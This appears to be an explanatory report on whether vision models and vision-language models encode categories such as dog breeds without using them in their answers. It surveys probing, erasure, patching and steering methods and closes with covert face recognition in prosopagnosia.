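# Whether vision models encode high-level categories that their outputs do not use

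## What it means to encode a category and not use it

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns something about it, such as a label or a sentence. To produce that answer it computes many intermediate numbers, which sometimes distinguish things that the answer does not. For example, a model asked what is in a photograph of a Pekinese, a small long-haired dog with a flat face, might answer "a dog" or "a Shih-Tzu". If a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers for many photographs of dogs then identifies the Pekinese correctly, the breed was recoverable from those numbers even though the model's answer didn't give it.

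Vision models commonly mistake one dog breed for another. ImageNet, a labelled photo collection used to train many image classifiers, includes the label "Pekinese", which *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) groups with 30 other toy dogs, including the Shih-Tzu and the Pomeranian. *Exploring the Distinctiveness and Fidelity of the Descriptions* (2024) reports a less excusable mistake, in which OpenFlamingo, an early open model that answers questions about images, identified a Bernese Mountain Dog in a photograph as a "Poodle". That answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to encode the breed or encoded it without using it.

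### From image to answer

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,528 numbers. The *vision encoder*, the network that processes the image, passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights set by training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its *activations*. They can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses vectors of 1,024 to 1,280 numbers per image from the encoders of six vision-language models. Researchers often choose the last layer before the output because it is closest to the model's behaviour. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*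 (2026) does this for 162 models.

An image classifier ends in a *classification head*, a layer that turns the activations h into one score per label by computing Wh + b. Each label has its own row of weights in W, and the label with the highest score is the top answer. A *vision-language model* (VLM) joins the encoder to a language model. In the two VLMs that Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) study in *Encoded but Unused*, the encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, and a projection converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes in the converted vectors, followed by the question, and generates an answer.

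Some recent models have no separate encoder and feed image patches straight into the network that also handles text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares this design with the usual one and finds it somewhat weaker at visual understanding. These models still have activations for the image, but there is no obvious boundary between processing the image and producing the answer.

### Encoded, used and read out

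A *high-level category* is the kind of thing an object is, such as a dog, a Pekinese, a pine tree or the face of a known person. Colour, texture, shape and position are not high-level categories, though they may be evidence for one.

A layer *encodes* a category if a simple decoder, given only that layer's activations, recovers the category better than suitable controls do. The decoder is usually a linear probe, a linear classifier that the researcher trains without changing the model. It has to work on new images. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) explains that a decoder that separates one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog shows only that the two pictures produce different patterns, which is already true in the retina. To provide evidence about the categories, the decoder has to succeed with other cats and dogs.

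An output *uses* a category if changing only the information about that category inside the model changes the output. The *readout* is the part of the model that computes the output from the activations under study. A *dissociation* is a result in which one measure of a capacity succeeds while another fails, as in the Pekinese example, where the probe succeeds and the model's answer fails. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the gap between encoding and use as a standing problem for research on both brains and artificial networks. They propose removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

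This report deliberately uses "encoded" in a weaker sense than many neuroscientists and philosophers give "represented". *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and plays a role in the system because of that information. On that account, a category that no later process uses would not be represented, however well a probe recovers it.

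A claim that a model encodes a category, or that it does not use one, needs to specify a layer. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the border between encoder and readout depends on the stage being studied. Suppose a VLM's encoder separates Pekinese from Shih-Tzus, but the projection into the language model loses the distinction. The breed is then present at the encoder's last layer but unused in the answer, and it is absent at the first layer of the language model. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different repairs.

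A claim that a model uses a category should specify the output. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 6.4 for Shih-Tzu and 6.0 for Pekinese. A researcher then replaces the breed information in the activations with that of a pug. The Pekinese score drops to 2.0 and the pug score rises to 5.5, but Shih-Tzu stays first at 6.4. The model therefore uses the breed information if the output is the full set of scores, but not if it is the top answer for this photograph. Across a thousand photographs, the same replacement would probably change some top answers, so the claim should also specify which images it covers. The task matters too, because the same model may use the breed to answer "Which breed is this?" but not "Is there an animal in this picture?", which doesn't require it.

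*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) shows that weakening the same units can have opposite effects on different outputs. Shu altered the background texture of images and measured how much this changed the gap between two class scores in a vision transformer, a common type of encoder. He then weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units to the alteration. Averaged over 264 new images, the background's effect on one pair of classes grew by 19.25 × 10⁻⁵ on the model's score scale, while its effect on another pair shrank by 10.90 × 10⁻⁵ in the same pass through the network. These effects are tiny, come from a single-author preprint, and concern backgrounds rather than object categories. Still, they make it hard to label a group of units "used" or "unused" without specifying the output.

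A VLM can give different answers about the same image on different tries. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, queried the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B 64 times per image and used the true label to pick the best answer, which was much more specific than the answer from a single try. They conclude that the model has the finer knowledge and tends not to express it. That may well be right, but the best of 64 answers could also be correct by luck. One of their test sets covers 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and random guessing among the 37 names would produce the right one at least once in 64 tries about 83% of the time. A stronger test is whether the model gives a breed's name more often for photographs of that breed than for photographs of others.

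### Five situations that look alike

When a vision model is shown a picture of a Pekinese and answers "a dog" or "a Shih-Tzu", at least five explanations are compatible with that answer. Telling them apart requires decoding the model's activations and intervening on them.

| Situation | Does a simple decoder find the breed? | Effect of changing the breed information |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | There is nothing to change |
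| No label for it | Yes | No breed name can appear, though other scores may move |
| Ignored | Yes | None on the output in question |
| Outweighed | Yes | Scores move, but the top answer may stay |
| Worded or scored wrongly | Yes | The answer or its probabilities move, but the grade may not |

An encoder that seems to lack information about a category usually has some. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) connected several frozen image encoders to a language model. One of them, BEIT, seemed to pass on little about the kind of object in the picture, which could have been due to the encoder or the connection. Linear probes suggested it was the encoder, since they found less fine-grained category information in BEIT than in the other two encoders, though far more than in an untrained network.

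The lack of a label for a category does not by itself show that a classifier doesn't use the category. If the finest label in the classifier's list is "dog", W has no row for "Pekinese" and the head cannot return that word. But if the head identifies dogs partly through features peculiar to flat-faced breeds, it uses breed information to produce the coarser label.

A linear head with weight matrix W ignores a direction v in its input activations if Wv = 0, because shifting the activations along v then changes no score. Such directions must exist whenever there are more activations than labels. With 1,024 activations, a head with 1,000 labels ignores at least 24 independent directions, and a head with ten labels ignores at least 1,014. A whole category could lie along these directions, but whether one ever does is an empirical question.

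A category is *outweighed* when it influences the output but something else has a stronger, opposing influence. The stronger influence may be a texture, a background or an expectation raised by the wording of the question. Removing it should lead the model to give the right answer, which would not happen if the readout did not use the category at all.

This difference affects how to interpret published error rates. Veikherman and colleagues sort VLM errors into those where the model lacks the needed visual evidence and those where the evidence is there but "not successfully used", for instance when a model calls a red traffic light green. They estimate that the evidence was there in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and in 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions were about colour, material and shape, so the figures do not carry over to categories. The figures also combine several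 of the situations above. When a probe finds the evidence but the answer is wrong, the language model may not have used the evidence, or may have used it but given more weight to other information.

In the last situation, which is easy to overlook, the model's answer is correct but less specific than the label, such as "dog" for a Pekinese. Angheben and colleagues therefore grade answers on a six-step scale that runs from wrong, through refusals and generic answers, up to the exact name or something more specific. On photographs of cars and aircraft, where the labels name particular models, almost 75% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were correct but generic. Accepting only the exact label would count all of these as recognition failures. It might also exclude "Pekingese", the more common spelling, when the label is "Pekinese".

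The labels can also be wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) scored several models against ImageNet's original labels and against corrected ones, and all of them did considerably better on the corrected set. The answer format also affected scores. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did worse when they answered freely than when they chose from given labels, while LLaVA-OV and Qwen3-VL did better. An apparent gap between what a model encodes and what it answers can therefore come partly from the test's labels and answer format.

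### Why the pixels already contain the category

If a person can tell from the photograph that the dog is a Pekinese, the pixels determine its breed. The model does contain that information, but the image file already contained it before any model processed it.

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) between an image X and its label Y measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, for an observer with unlimited computing power. By the data processing inequality, applying a function t to the image cannot increase it: I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). A vision encoder is such a function, so its activations hold at most as much information about the breed as the pixels did, and usually less.

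What the encoder adds is accessibility. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain this with an intercepted message in cipher. The ciphertext has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, yet it is useless to a reader who cannot. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to apply. H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when it guesses Y from X, with surprise measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without access to X. The usable information is the difference:

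I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is roughly what a linear probe measures, and processing can increase it. Suppose a photograph shows one of two breeds with equal probability, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on raw pixels does no better than chance, the usable information in the pixels is zero. If the best linear classifier on the activations always gives the true breed a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is 0.15 bits and the usable information is 0.85 bits. The encoder has put information that was already in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use, without adding any mutual information.

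Researchers who study biological vision reached much the same view. The eye delivers something close to pixels, and as Rust (2017) explains in *Do rats see like we see?*, one object can produce very different pixel patterns at different distances and under different light, while different objects can produce similar ones. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, call this "object tangling". All views of Pekinese form one cloud of points in the space of retinal responses, all views of Shih-Tzus form another, and the two clouds wind through each other so that no flat boundary separates them. Later stages of visual processing separate the clouds. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) finds that a linear decoder does better on macaque recordings from the brain area V4 than on raw pixels, and better still on recordings from the inferior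 temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision. The decoded properties were an object's size and position, so the result illustrates the change of format but doesn't show it for categories.

The definition of "encoded" requires a *simple* decoder because a sufficiently powerful one would itself be a vision model. It would find an animal's breed in the raw pixels, so its success would not show that the network under study encodes the breed. How simple the decoder should be depends partly on the readout. A classification head is linear, so a linear probe on the same activations is a fair match. A language model has many nonlinear layers and might extract a category that a linear probe misses, so a failed probe is weaker evidence of absence when the readout is a language model.

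Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they exploit any difference between two sets of patterns, including differences the system itself never uses. A successful linear probe can therefore support the claim that a category is available in an easily decoded format, but it cannot show that any later stage of processing uses it.

When a model seems to encode a category that its output does not use, two questions arise. The first is the empirical question of whether a specified layer encodes the category and a specified output fails to use it. Answering it takes both a decoder and an intervention, and many published results include only the decoder. The second is whether such a model *sees* the category, which measurement alone will not settle. Anyone who thinks a state must do something in the system to count as a representation will be inclined to say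 no. But the same question arises about people with certain brain injuries, whose brains show signs of distinguishing faces they cannot identify, and a flat "no" is harder to give in their case.

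## How category information is detected and how its use is tested

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that called a Pekinese "a dog" had encoded the breed. The usual first step is to run some thousands of photographs of known breeds through the model, save the activations at one layer and train a linear probe on them. For activations h, the probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where Ah + b has the same form as a classification head, with one row of A per breed, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the true breed tends to get a high probability.

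The researcher then tests the probe on new photographs. With 37 equally common breeds, guessing would be right 2.7% of the time, so a probe that is right 80% of the time is clearly using information that predicts breed. It is harder to determine what that information is, and whether the probe's accuracy is due to the activations or to the probe itself.

### Control tasks and baselines

A probe with enough capacity can learn to predict labels that the model does not encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They also built a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo was not trained on these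 tags, so a probe could only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

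The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted part of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

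The method needs some adaptation for photographs because, unlike words, they mostly don't recur. If each photograph had its own random label, every probe would score at chance on new photographs. A useful control has to assign its random labels to something that recurs. To test whether activations encode "toy dog" as opposed to "hound", for example, a researcher could sort the same breeds at random into two made-up groups. If the probe does equally well on the made-up groups, it is probably recognising breeds and memorising which group each belongs to.

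The control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a given internal state of a language model into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. The equivalent for dogs would be to shuffle breed labels among photographs with the same kind of background, in case a probe could identify Pekinese just because most of them were photographed on sofas.

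*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the original design, which gives each word a fixed random tag. It argues that this makes the task unnatural, because "love" is always a noun or always a verb and the ideal solver is a pure memoriser. Selectivity does seem to measure only how much of a probe's score memorising could explain. A probe that reads coat colour instead of breed could also be highly selective, so high selectivity doesn't show that the activations encode breed. Some later summaries claim more for the measure. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property.

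Two other baselines are standard. A probe on raw pixels shows how well the category can be linearly decoded from the input alone. A probe on an untrained network with the same architecture shows how well it can be decoded without training, since even random weights combine pixels nonlinearly in ways a linear probe can use. If the probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, training did not make the category more accessible.

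Subtracting a baseline's score can mislead when the baseline and the activations carry different parts of the same information. Suppose coat colour alone identifies the breed in 30% of photographs, the activations identify it in 50%, and a probe with access to both reaches 70%. Plain subtraction credits the activations with 20 points, although they add 40 to what colour provides. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline B to both probes and compute

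Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance and the 0 fills the space that h would take. In RoBERTa, a language model, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditioning on the input word vectors showed that only the part already present in those vectors faded, while the part that the network had worked out from context persisted much deeper. For a claim about high-level categories, B could be colour, texture or background, and the question becomes whether the activations carry the breed over and above those.

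### Reading activations without labels

A probe finds only the categories that the researcher has labels for. Two other methods avoid this limit, at some cost in reliability.

The *logit lens* applies to the language model inside a VLM. At each position in the text, a language model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its results. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by an "unembedding" matrix U, which gives one score, or *logit*, for each entry in the vocabulary. The lens applies U to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

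early scores = U h_ℓ

If "dog" ranks high at layer 15, the activations at that layer already point toward the word. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) also uses the *tuned lens*, a refinement that first passes h_ℓ through a learned linear map (plus a constant) because earlier layers may not share the final layer's format.

The lens is closer to the model's behaviour than a probe is, since it uses the model's own output matrix. But it shows only what the model would output if processing stopped early, and later layers may overwrite that. It can also score only tokens in the model's vocabulary. A model may split "Pekinese" into pieces, the first of which could also begin "Peking", so a low rank for the breed is hard to interpret.

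A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for categories without any word list. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a set of features, few of which are active at once:

f = ReLU(Eh + c),  ĥ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and E, D, c and d are learned. Training minimises the rebuilding error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of f, which pushes most features to zero. The researcher then looks at which images activate each feature. A feature that is active almost only for Pekinese is evidence that the model encodes the breed, and finding it requires no breed labels in training.

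Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can decompose the same activations in many ways. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which individual features were unstable across independently trained SAEs, although the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A Pekinese feature may therefore be missing because of the particular training run. If one does appear, researchers still need to test whether the model uses it, as they would for a direction found by a probe.

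### Why a failed probe proves little

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Amnesic Probing* that if a probe scores at chance, the model cannot be using the information. This holds for an ideal decoder, but a real probe can miss information that the model uses. The probe may have had too few training images, or the information may be in a nonlinear format that later layers can decode but the probe can't. The researcher may also have probed the wrong layer or given the probe the wrong summary of the image.

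That last problem is common in vision. An encoder that divides an image into a 24 by 24 grid produces 576 vectors, one per patch, and researchers often average them into one before training a probe. If a small dog in the background covers six patches, those make up about 1% of the average, and differences among sofas and lawns in the other 570 can easily obscure the dog's contribution. Averaging also discards each vector's location in the image. The language model in a typical VLM receives the patch vectors separately, so a probe on their average may miss breed information that is available to the language model.

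Many encoders compute a summary vector, the CLS token, which can also lose small objects. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, used photographs that each contained a main object and a secondary one, such as a cat or dog with a bench, chair, couch or bed. In BLIP, a model trained for image captioning, a linear probe on the CLS token identified the main object about as well as a probe on the average of the object's own patches (0.91 against 0.92). For the secondary object, the probe on the CLS token scored 0.66 and the probe on the object's own patches scored 0.81. Probing only the CLS token would therefore underestimate how much information the encoder kept about the secondary object.

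The choice of layer also mattered. In several of the nine encoders that Khajuria and colleagues tested, including BLIP and CLIP, accuracy for secondary objects began to fall in the last few layers. Researchers most often probe the last layer, which is reasonable for finding what information the output can draw on. But failing to detect an object there is weak evidence that the network never encoded it.

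A probe's failure to detect a category is most informative when the probe receives the same input as the readout and is at least as powerful. A probe can meet both conditions when the readout is a classification head, but not when it is a language model.

### Decodable properties that a model does not need

The clearest evidence that a successful probe doesn't prove a network uses the information it detects comes from language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it was useless for the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would score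 50%. For one typical network, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on ordinary pairs.

Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the same comparison gave 63.1% and 63.8%, which is lower but still above chance, and still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task. Most VLMs also start with an encoder trained earlier for another purpose, so information about breed that a probe finds in the encoder may be left over from that earlier training.

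In an artificial task, a network compared the first letters of two strings. Researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep unneeded information simply because nothing in training removes it.

These experiments show that a network can encode information its training task did not require, but they do not quite show that the trained network does not use it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one, and finding out whether it does requires changing its activations.

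### Erasure

Elazar and colleagues made such a change in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, then projected the activations onto the directions this classifier did not use, so that it could no longer tell the labels apart. They trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always predicting the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

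| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction, intact | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
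| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe's accuracy at identifying phrase boundaries was about 25 percentage points above chance, yet erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt it severely. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that erasure caused (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is the stronger evidence that a model can encode information it does not use.

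The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. They then supplied the correct labels for the erased property and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

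The null result for phrase boundaries also has limits. It comes from runs in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Erasing information at the last layer also tests only what comes after that layer. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as they suggest.

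Later methods remove less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that the repeated projection takes out information beyond its target and recommends two replacements. Mean projection removes one direction per class. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, after which no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, with the activations here called h,

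h′ = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Read from right to left, the formula first centres the activations and rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that varies with the property. The formula returns that part to its original scale and subtracts it. For 45 parts of speech, this removes at most 44 directions, whereas the older procedure removed 585.

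LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* stresses that a nonlinear decoder may still recover the property after erasure. If erasing the breed with LEACE leaves a linear classification head's answers unchanged, that is good evidence that the head doesn't use the breed. The same result is weaker evidence when the readout is a language model, because a language model is nonlinear and might use breed information that LEACE didn't remove.

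### Patching, steering and image-by-image agreement

Erasing a category from the activations may leave the readout with inputs unlike any it received in training. *Activation patching* replaces the information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on an image of a Pekinese and an image of a pug, copies the activations at one layer from the pug's run into the Pekinese's run, and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to "pug", something in the copied activations determines the answer.

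That something could be the pug's colour or the carpet it sat on, since a full patch copies everything. A narrower patch copies only the part that lies in the breed directions:

h′ = h_Pekinese + Q(h_pug − h_Pekinese)

where Q projects onto the directions that a probe or LEACE identified. Hu and colleagues caution that patching results can vary with how the researcher constructs the replacement and how they score the effect, so a null result should hold up under more than one choice.

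*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, typically the difference between the average activations for two categories, multiplied by a strength α: h′ = h + αv. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept with a steering vector is a special case of the erasure method LEACE, the case where the activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in all directions. It also describes how to switch a concept by reversing its relation to the activations instead of cancelling it, as erasure does. A successful steering experiment shows that the output can respond to a direction, but almost any direction will disturb the output if α is large enough. The added vector should therefore be about as long as the natural difference between the categories, and it should have more effect than random vectors of the same length.

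With all these interventions, the rest of the network may react to the change. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly made up for the removal of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have used the information, or it may have had a backup. Measuring the layers between the intervention and the output helps distinguish these two cases, because a backup should produce some change there.

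A weaker test requires no intervention. For each photograph, the researcher records the probe's confidence in the true breed and whether the model named that breed. If the model uses the information the probe detects, it should answer correctly more often when the probe's confidence is high, even among photographs of one breed. If no such relation appears across many photographs, that is evidence against use. A positive relation is hard to interpret, because blur in a photograph can make both the probe and the model less accurate. Neuroscientists rely heavily on tests of this kind because they can rarely erase information about a category from a brain.

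### A network with two units

A network with two units shows how these tests can agree or conflict. Each image has a shape s (+1 for a dog's, −1 for a cat's) and a texture t (+1 for dog fur, −1 for cat fur), and all four combinations are equally common. The units are h1 = s + t and h2 = s − t, and the network's output is h1 − h2. A positive output means "dog".

The output equals (s + t) − (s − t) = 2t, so it depends only on fur, although both of the network's units encode shape.

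| Image | h1 | h2 | Output | Output with shape erased | Output with h2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog shape, dog fur | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog shape, cat fur | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cat shape, dog fur | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat shape, cat fur | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A linear probe that adds the units gets h1 + h2 = 2s and identifies the shape every time. Linear probes do worse on an arbitrary control label, such as whether shape and fur match, where they get at most three of the four combinations right. This failure is misleading, because |h1| − |h2| gives the label exactly and a nonlinear readout could use it.

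Erasing shape removes the part of the activations along the direction (1, 1), which leaves h1 = t and h2 = −t, so the output is still 2t. Patching in that part from an image with the other shape does not change the output, and neither does steering, because each adds the same number to both units and the subtraction cancels it. The probe's reading of shape is also unrelated to the output across images. All the tests aimed at shape indicate that the network encodes it but does not use it.

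Deleting h2, by contrast, makes the output h1 = s + t, which depends on shape. An image with dog fur then scores 2 if it has a dog's shape and 0 if it has a cat's. The intact network does not have this dependence, because h2 cancels the shape signal in h1. A researcher who saw only the deletion experiment might wrongly conclude that the network uses shape. Patching h2 alone can mislead in a similar way. If the first image in the table receives h2 = −2 from the third, which differs from it only in shape, the output jumps to 4, a value that no real image produces.

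Deleting or patching a single unit tests the effect of everything that unit encodes, in a network whose normal activity has been disrupted. To test whether a network uses a category, the intervention has to change activity along the direction that encodes the category, which will often involve many units.

An SAE would probably miss shape here. Every image has exactly one nonzero unit, so the sparsest description uses four features, one for each combination of shape and fur. Separate features for shape and fur would require two active features per image and incur a larger sparsity penalty. The absence of a shape feature would then be due more to this penalty than to the network.

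Erasure can also give misleading results if the images are badly chosen. In ordinary photographs, animals with a dog's shape nearly always have dog fur. Suppose the network's output is 2t, where t stands for fur and s for shape. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, LEACE removes everything that covaries with shape, including much of the fur signal, and the output becomes 2t − 1.6s. An ordinary dog's score drops from 2 to 0.4, which wrongly suggests that the network relied on shape. Images that break the correlation, such as a cat's shape with dog fur, solve the problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of the main task.

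### How much unrequested information reaches the output scores

A VLM scores its whole vocabulary before it produces a word, so its output contains more information than its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple asked how much information about an image remains in those scores when the question doesn't require it.

Researchers gave three vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, an image and a question such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" and asked for a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes on the activations that produced the reply, on the two highest output scores (in practice those for "yes" and "no"), and on progressively longer lists of the highest scores. One probe predicted whether a photograph contained a person, using only questions about other things. Another predicted the colour of the object the question was about in computer-generated scenes of cubes,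 spheres and cylinders.

| What the probe received | Person in the photograph? | Colour of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the best layer | 94% | 85% |
| The top 2 scores | 50% | 14% |
| The top 70 or so scores | 73% | 85% |
| Several hundred scores | 92% | 85% |
| Several hundred scores, with only the top 20 visible | 58% | 48% |
| Chance | 50% | 12% |

The "yes" and "no" scores, which decide the answer, carried no detectable information about whether a person was present. A few hundred scores carried nearly as much of this information as the activations did. The other two models showed the same pattern. The lack of this information in the "yes" and "no" scores isn't a fault in the model, since the person is irrelevant to a question about a bicycle.

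The probes behind these figures might have inferred part of their answers from the object named in the question, since some objects, such as a skateboard, make a person likely. Conditional probing, with the question as the baseline, would measure how much they inferred this way. The study also decodes without intervening, so scores that vary with the presence of a person could reflect something that usually accompanies people, such as clothing.

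The colour probe helps show where information is lost. The top 70 scores hold as much colour information as the best layer, so the model does not discard colour early. Nearly all the loss happens when the researcher, or the model's sampling procedure, uses only the highest scores. The model can therefore give a wrong or vague answer even when its scores still distinguish the right one.

### Establishing that a category is encoded and unused

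A convincing case would combine several pieces of evidence, all for the same layer, output and set of images.

- A linear probe recovers the category in new images and beats raw pixels, an untrained network and a suitable control task. Colour, texture and background are balanced across the categories, or the probe is conditioned on them.
- Erasing the category at that layer leaves the output unchanged, within a margin stated in advance. Probes confirm that the erasure worked, including nonlinear ones if the readout is nonlinear.
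- Swapping in another category's information, by patching or steering at natural strength, also leaves the output unchanged.
- The same interventions do change some other output that ought to depend on the category, such as the answer to "Which breed is this?", or the same methods detect a property that the output is known to use. Without such a check, a null result may only mean that the intervention was too weak.
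- Measurements at later layers give no sign that a backup has compensated for the change.

Few published studies of vision models come close to this. Imperfect probes also add uncertainty to counts of the errors a model makes despite encoding the right category, though researchers can put bounds on that uncertainty.

Nearly all of these tests require access to a model's activations, and the tests of use also require the ability to change them. Outsiders have both for models with published weights, but for most commercial models they get only the text of the answer and sometimes a few output scores. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 scores, and in their simulation, a probe on 20 scores beat chance with about 100 queries. An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a closed model encodes more than its answer reveals, but cannot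 erase the category and see whether the answer changes. Only the developers of the most capable closed models can test whether those models use the category.

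## Patients and brain scans

In the 1980s, neuropsychologists described patients who could not tell whose face they were looking at, even though their sweating or reaction times differed between that face and others. These patients are the usual model for a system that encodes a category but fails to report it, but researchers disagree about what is wrong with them. Their face recognition may be intact but cut off from speech and awareness, or it may be damaged and still work well enough to affect these more sensitive tests.

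### Covert recognition of faces

People with *prosopagnosia* cannot recognise familiar people by their faces, though they may still know them by voice or name. It can follow damage to visual areas on both sides of the brain, and some people have it from birth. It resembles associative agnosia, in which people cannot identify objects that they see well enough to copy. Philosophers cite associative agnosia when they argue about whether people see categories.

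Bauer (1984), in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, tested one patient with a method from lie detection. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and people tend to sweat slightly more when something matters to them. Bauer showed the patient faces of famous people and of the patient's family, and gave him five names for each face, one of them correct. The patient could not identify any of the faces unprompted, and he did no better than guessing when he had to choose among the five names. But his skin conductance indicated the correct name far more accurately than his choices did.

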